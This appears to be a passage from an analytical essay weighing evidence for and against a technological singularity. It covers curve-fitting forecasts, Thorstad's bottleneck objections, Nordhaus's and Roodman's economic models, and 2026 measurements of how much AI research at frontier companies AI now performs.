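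A hyperbolic trend does not determine what happens after it breaks down. The pace of change could fall, as Korotayev expects, or level off at a high rate. The pattern may also come partly from how people compile lists of milestones. They know the recent past in more detail and divide it more finely, so the intervals between milestones would shrink towards the present even if the pace of change had been constant.

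### Estimating a ceiling early

Logistic forecasts are also difficult because the ceiling becomes clear only once growth has slowed substantially, a problem Magee met when he fitted a logistic curve to Moore's early data. Modis's curve reaches its midpoint at his last milestone, so he has to infer the entire second half from the first.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), Jin, Ni and colleagues make a similar inference about AI. They fitted a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of research, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They concluded that the current wave would grow fastest around 2024 and decline around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation emerged. Their data end in 2023, just before the predicted year of fastest growth. Their forecast of decline also assumes that no fundamental innovation emerges, whereas Kurzweil's argument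 relies on new technologies taking over as old ones slow. They also counted AI systems rather than measuring how well the systems perform.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined performance directly. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier results on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. Progress had accelerated on three measures: a general index of capabilities, an index of mathematical ability, and the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. A pair of straight lines fitted these three best, with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, improving two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line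 fitted best.

These results are evidence against a peak in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. The shape of the curve remains uncertain because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The measures also exclude cost. Developers were using more computation for each answer, so performance per dollar may have accelerated less than performance itself.

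## Whether past trends can rule out a break caused by AI

In 2011, Magee and Devezas had records only of machines that people had designed. Vinge's forecast is about what happens after machines take over the design work, so a steady trend before then cannot refute it.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses airline pilots to illustrate why machines that replace human intelligence might differ from earlier inventions. Going from two pilots per plane to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes any limit on it. Steam and electricity multiplied human work, but people still had to direct that work.

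The growth equation dX/dt = kXᵃ can also express the difference. Let X be the level of technology and R the research effort, and suppose that dX/dt = R·Xᵇ. If ideas get harder to find, b is below 1, and R has to keep rising just to hold the percentage growth rate steady. R depends on population, education and budgets while people do the research, but on X if machines do it. If R is then proportional to Xᵐ, dX/dt is proportional to Xᵇ⁺ᵐ, and X reaches infinity at a finite date if b + m is above 1. Past trends contain information about b but almost none about m.

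This gap in the evidence does not support a confident forecast of an explosion either. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that Kurzweil and Modis disagree mainly about which curve to fit, and that this choice largely determines the forecast. They give examples of forecasts that were too high and too low. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

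### Harder problems and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad replies that machines would run into the same obstacles as people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would follow, ending with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

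Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, much like fishing in a pond that is never restocked. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and chip makers kept Moore's law going by spending enormously more on it. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing humans with machines would not remove it.

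Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over a period with about 21 doublings, assuming one every two years, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. If each doubling of computing power raised research effort by more than that, growth would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, which would raise effort by 100 percent. Diminishing returns of the size seen in chips would therefore not prevent an explosion if AI could do all of the research.

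Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks addresses that condition. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, he argues that a process can run no faster than its slowest parts allow. If machines speed up 90 percent of the work without limit but leave the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If they speed up 99 percent, it becomes at most a hundred times faster. For AI, the slow parts could include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck of this size would rule out infinite growth but not a drastic break.

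Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But the argument depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

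Thorstad presents these points as reasons to demand strong evidence for an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't claim they prove one is impossible. He finds the existing evidence thin. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers produce proportionately better designs, and he cites the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, and that it doesn't show whether the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. His case is weaker against Vinge, who expected the future to become unpredictable once any greater-than-human intelligence existed, than against forecasts of growth by many orders of magnitude.

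### Tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in American economic data. He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20 percent a year. He derived his tests from a model in which firms combine labour with rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to an input as it becomes cheaper. If it is below 1, information capital takes a shrinking share of costs and the slow inputs determine the overall pace, as the energy component did in the earlier example of the $1,000 machine. If it is above 1, information capital takes over nearly all production, and because it also produces more of itself, growth rises without limit. In one simulation by Nordhaus, with constant labour, capital improving by 10 percent a year and an elasticity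 of 1.25, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

He ran one test on consumer demand and six on production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative: the share falls slightly |
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds 1 | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
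| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive: at the recent trend it reaches 80 percent around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the overall ratio has fallen slowly |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Positive: 80 percent is more than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains in computing raise productivity in other industries | Negative: no broad rise |

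Four of the seven tests were negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive. The 80 percent mark matters because growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year at about that point. Even a positive result on consumer demand would not have indicated a singularity, because a shift in spending can raise overall growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing industry.

The tests are good evidence that computing had not transformed the American economy by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about later decades. Nordhaus projected the two positive trends at their past pace, but his theory predicts that such trends speed up, so the projections may put the date too late. His model also concerns machines replacing labour throughout the economy, whereas a feedback loop inside AI research could run for some time before it appeared in national statistics.

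### Twelve thousand years of world output

David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a far longer record and got a very different answer. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (June 2020), he fitted a model to estimates of gross world product (the total output of the world economy) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The paper predates the recent advances in AI.

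Roughly, the model sets the growth rate of output Y equal to sYᴮ + δ + ε, where s is a constant, δ covers steady gains and losses such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock. The shocks produce a range of possible histories instead of a single curve, so an epidemic might delay an invention by centuries. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes growth hyperbolic: each doubling of output raises sYᴮ, the main part of the growth rate, by about 46 percent. In the fitted model, the median year in which world output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

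Roodman does not take the predicted infinity literally, and his own checks give reason to distrust the date. Since 1960, growth has fallen increasingly below what the model predicts. When he used data only up to 2000, the median year was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. Fitting the model to world population alone gives 2175. The model fits output per person so badly that the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

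Roodman's paper challenges the assumption that steady growth is normal. He says standard economic models produce steady growth only when economists assume that some input grows steadily. Once every input depends on output, growth tends to speed up or collapse. It can speed up even while research becomes less productive, because better technology also yields more capital and labour to invest in research. In one of his simulations, an accelerating economy destroys its natural resources and output falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and names AI as the most plausible cause of a great increase. A century of constant improvement rates is too short a record to rule out such an increase, but Roodman's data don't isolate the effect of AI.

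### AI's part in AI research

A more direct test is whether AI research goes faster because AI does some of it. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish figures on this. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast the field advances.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes a way to track the share of the company's research done by AI, using an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, and Claude investigated how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated each kind of task. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction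 while a person supervised. That share was under 1 percent in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

The index shows that AI does more of the work, as judged by Anthropic's own models, but it does not measure how fast research goes. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborated on most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

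OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its researchers handed to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that researchers had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but this too is evidence of more work rather than faster progress, since extra experiments speed up progress only if they are worth running.

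Researchers disagree widely about how much productivity must rise to speed up the whole field. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making each researcher about five times faster would be enough. The estimates differ largely because of disagreement about bottlenecks, above all how far faster work can make up for limited computing power.

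The best evidence of faster progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level.

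This is what the early part of Good's feedback loop should look like, but the evidence has serious gaps. The estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, and the 80 percent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

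A faster pace also has other possible causes. The earlier acceleration of about 90 percent in Epoch AI's index began in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. An intelligence explosion would require each gain in ability to bring the next one sooner, and a single increase in the pace does not show that, even if AI caused most of the increase.

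Agents also have particular trouble with research that has no easily checked answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. The study measures ability, so it doesn't show whether any company is getting more work done or making faster progress. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that choosing a direction and judging results could be the slow part of research, as Thorstad's bottleneck argument would predict.

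### Where the forecasts stand

As of December 2026, the main forecast dates have not yet passed. Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and the singularity to occur in 2045. Vinge's window runs until 2030, although the thirty years he gave in 1993 for greater-than-human intelligence to arrive ended in 2023. Several older dates have passed without the predicted event, including the end of the twentieth century (Good), 2025 (Adams) and 13 November 2026, the date von Foerster and colleagues calculated for an infinite world population.

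Current forecasts differ most over when AI will be able to do research by itself, the point at which Vinge's cause would fully take effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Both run companies that are trying to build one, so they have unusual knowledge but also a reason to be optimistic.

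On the other side, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He compares forecasts with data from companies' own work, using the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid automation, overshot both by a factor of more than 110. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest economic effects over ten years and, as Fisher and Severini note, is sceptical of any longer forecast.

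Magee and Devezas argued in 2011 that no singularity was imminent, and fifteen years later none has happened. If computer hardware had kept improving at the 19 to 37 percent a year that Koh and Magee measured for information technology, performance per dollar would have grown 14-fold to 112-fold over that time. The yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported for 2005 would have multiplied it by about 33,000, even without the further acceleration he expected. If computing per dollar has doubled every two to three years, as recent analyses found, the actual gain is between 32-fold and 180-fold, far closer to the projection from Koh and Magee's rates.

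The rise of AI itself is much harder to compare with their work, because none of Koh and Magee's six information series measures how well a machine reasons or does research. An engineer who extrapolated all six perfectly from 2011 could have predicted the approximate cost of computing in 2026, but not that a model would be leading a quarter of the research at the company that built it.
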